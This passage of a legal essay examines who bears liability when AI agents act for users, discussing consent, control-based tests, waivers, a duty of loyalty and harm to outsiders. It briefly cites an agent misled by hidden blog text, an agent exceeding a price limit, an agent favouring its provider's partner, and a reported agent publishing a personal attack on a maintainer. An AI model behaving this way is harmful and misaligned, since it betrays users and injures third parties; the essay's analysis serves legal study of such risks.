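In three of the four versions, the woman probably ends up paying, at least at first. This suggests an objection to verified authorisation, which is that it produces excellent evidence of her click but very little about the quality of the provider's work. She clicked once, while the provider chose the model, designed the screen, drafted the grant and decided how much the agent would trust the websites it read. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how accepting the terms of service transfers responsibility for safe use to the user, so that serious bugs are the only thing the provider can't avoid responsibility for.

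Treating the agent as a tool can have the same effect. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* called the agent "a tool, not a person". This meant that the user had accessed Amazon, which protected the company that supplied the tool.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) helps explain why users are exposed. Courts can usually assign responsibility for harm if either the user controls the system or the developer can foresee its uses and risks. With an AI agent, both the user's control and the developer's ability to foresee may be in doubt. A provider can then argue that it couldn't have predicted a particular purchase and that, in any case, the customer signed.

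The objection is right about broad approvals, but a narrow approval protects the user, as a payment mandate with a clear limit does. The user's protection therefore depends on which kind they give. The provider has much influence over this because it designs the approval screen, and a provider worried about lawsuits might prefer its customers to approve as much as possible.

### Making liability follow control

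One reply is to base liability on who could have prevented the harm, whatever the user signed. Kolt proposes asking how well each party could have prevented it and whether that party has the resources to put things right. The ability to prevent harm depends on things like access to safety tests and the power to change the agent's design. Basing liability on this ability avoids the perverse incentive in agency law, since a company that could have controlled its agent gains nothing by choosing not to.

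Kolt's test gives sensible results for the flight. The woman could easily have set a price limit, so she remains largely responsible for the careless grant. She could do almost nothing about hidden text in a blog, while the provider could have filtered what the agent read or asked her before the agent bought something non-refundable. The part of the test about resources needs more caution, because on its own it would make the richest company pay for every loss, even if that company had done nothing wrong.

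Yao reaches similar results by comparing users with people who hire independent contractors. A homeowner who hires a roofer chooses the result and leaves the method to him, so she generally isn't liable if he works negligently. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight also chooses only the result. Because an agent can't pay damages as a roofer can, Yao would hold the developer or the company that deployed the agent liable instead. If the agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao compares it to an employee who has gone off on business of his own, for which the employer isn't liable. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design.

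To tell these cases apart, a court would look in the agent's log for answers to four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Was the act within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible purchase, without confirmation?

For the $2,150 ticket with a clear limit, the answers are yes, yes, no and yes. The agent was still trying to get her to Lisbon but used a method she hadn't authorised, so her liability would depend on whether she had controlled or knowingly approved that method.

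The comparison is useful for harms such as negligence, but it doesn't release her from a contract with a seller who reasonably relied on her agent. The comparison also depends on logs that the provider usually keeps. Yao answers that if the logs are missing or self-serving, the court may assume the worst about whoever controlled them, which gives providers a good reason to keep proper records. This doesn't help when someone runs an open model on her own computer, because she may be the only person with any control over it.

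### What a user can't sign away

Courts and legislatures can also limit the effect of consent. Yao would let a provider rely on a waiver if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. If a user was given a clear explanation and then turned on a setting that let the agent buy fares of up to $400 without asking her, she would bear more of the blame for a bad $390 purchase. A line in the terms of service accepting "all actions taken by the agent" shouldn't have that effect.

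European law already restricts such terms. Under EU rules on unfair contract terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at her expense. A new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't let producers exclude their liability by contract. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover the loss from an overpriced ticket.

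If limits on consent make providers pay for more of their agents' mistakes, providers will charge more, ask for confirmation more often or refuse some tasks. Some users would accept the risk of a bad booking in exchange for a cheaper agent that interrupts them less. A reasonable compromise might let users accept small, specific risks of losing their own money, and leave the provider responsible for failures that users had no way to notice.

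### A duty of loyalty

Neither of these replies does much to address the favoured partner, since the agent stayed within the grant and nothing malfunctioned. The law could instead give providers a duty of loyalty to their users. Kolt suggests that agents might have to keep users' information confidential and disclose facts that could create a conflict of interest. A stricter version would presume disloyalty until the provider had explained the agent's actions and justified them as serving the user. In the example, the provider would have to explain why a $395 seat was better for her than a $310 one, and it may have a good answer, such as a shorter layover.

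The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the Consumer Reports Innovation Lab are working on this together in a project called Loyal Agents. Specialists in fields such as cryptography and policy are developing standards meant to ensure that an agent reliably serves its user. The project's work on identity includes South's paper for the OpenID Foundation and a proposal by South and colleagues for delegation tokens.

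These papers deal mostly with how to show whom an agent acts for and what it may do, not whether it served that person well. The agent that bought the $395 seat could have carried a valid delegation token. To test whether it favoured its provider, someone would have to give it many similar tasks and check whether it chose the provider's partners more often than price and quality could explain. Consumer organisations have long tested products in roughly this way. Making a provider pay when its agent failed the test would still require a legal duty.

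Defining exactly what loyalty requires would also be hard. A user may care about price, comfort and the climate, and her priorities may change from day to day. The provider has invested in the agent and expects to earn money from it, and Kolt leaves open how far the agent may serve those commercial interests. A ban on undisclosed commissions would be a modest start, and much easier to enforce than a general duty to find the user the best flight.

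### People who agreed to nothing

Kolt points out that an agent that pursues only its user's goals may also harm other people, for instance by running an online shop profitably through unfair pricing. The user can accept risks to her own money, but not on anyone else's behalf. Nothing in her grant or the provider's terms takes away a stranger's right to sue.

Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which a volunteer software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The person running the agent had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and hadn't read the post before it appeared. The agent would probably have passed an authorisation check, since it had permission to publish on that blog.

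The maintainer might sue the agent's operator. Under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if she authorised it or later ratified it. Permission to blog isn't obviously permission to defame someone, although leaving the post online after a complaint might look like ratification. The maintainer could also claim negligence, which requires harm of a kind that the operator could have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that foreseeability is difficult to prove with agents, because one prompt may lead to hundreds of decisions that the user never sees. It may become easier to prove as the risks become better known. After a few widely reported attacks of this kind, someone who lets an agent publish posts about real people without reading them will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

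Yao thinks the developer or the company that deployed the agent could bear the main liability if it let the agent publish such claims without review. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The evidence would include the operator's prompts, the agent's settings and scheduled tasks, drafts of the post and the times of publication. The victim starts with only the post. He first has to find out who ran the agent, and then usually needs a court to order that person and the companies involved to hand over their records.

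Verified authorisation would help someone harmed by an agent find out who authorised it. It wouldn't ensure that the person named could pay compensation, and a hobbyist running an agent at home may have very little money. Many countries address the same problem by requiring drivers to have insurance, which pays injured pedestrians even though they had no agreement with the driver or the insurer. Something similar could work for agents that publish, trade or control machinery, though insurers would first need enough data on accidents to set premiums.

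Smaller harms to outsiders may never reach a court. For example, when an agent reads emails from its user's friends, the provider may store them. EU data protection law largely exempts people who handle such messages for purely personal purposes, but not a company that processes them on a user's behalf. A friend could therefore ask the provider what data it holds about her, if she ever learned that an agent had read her emails.
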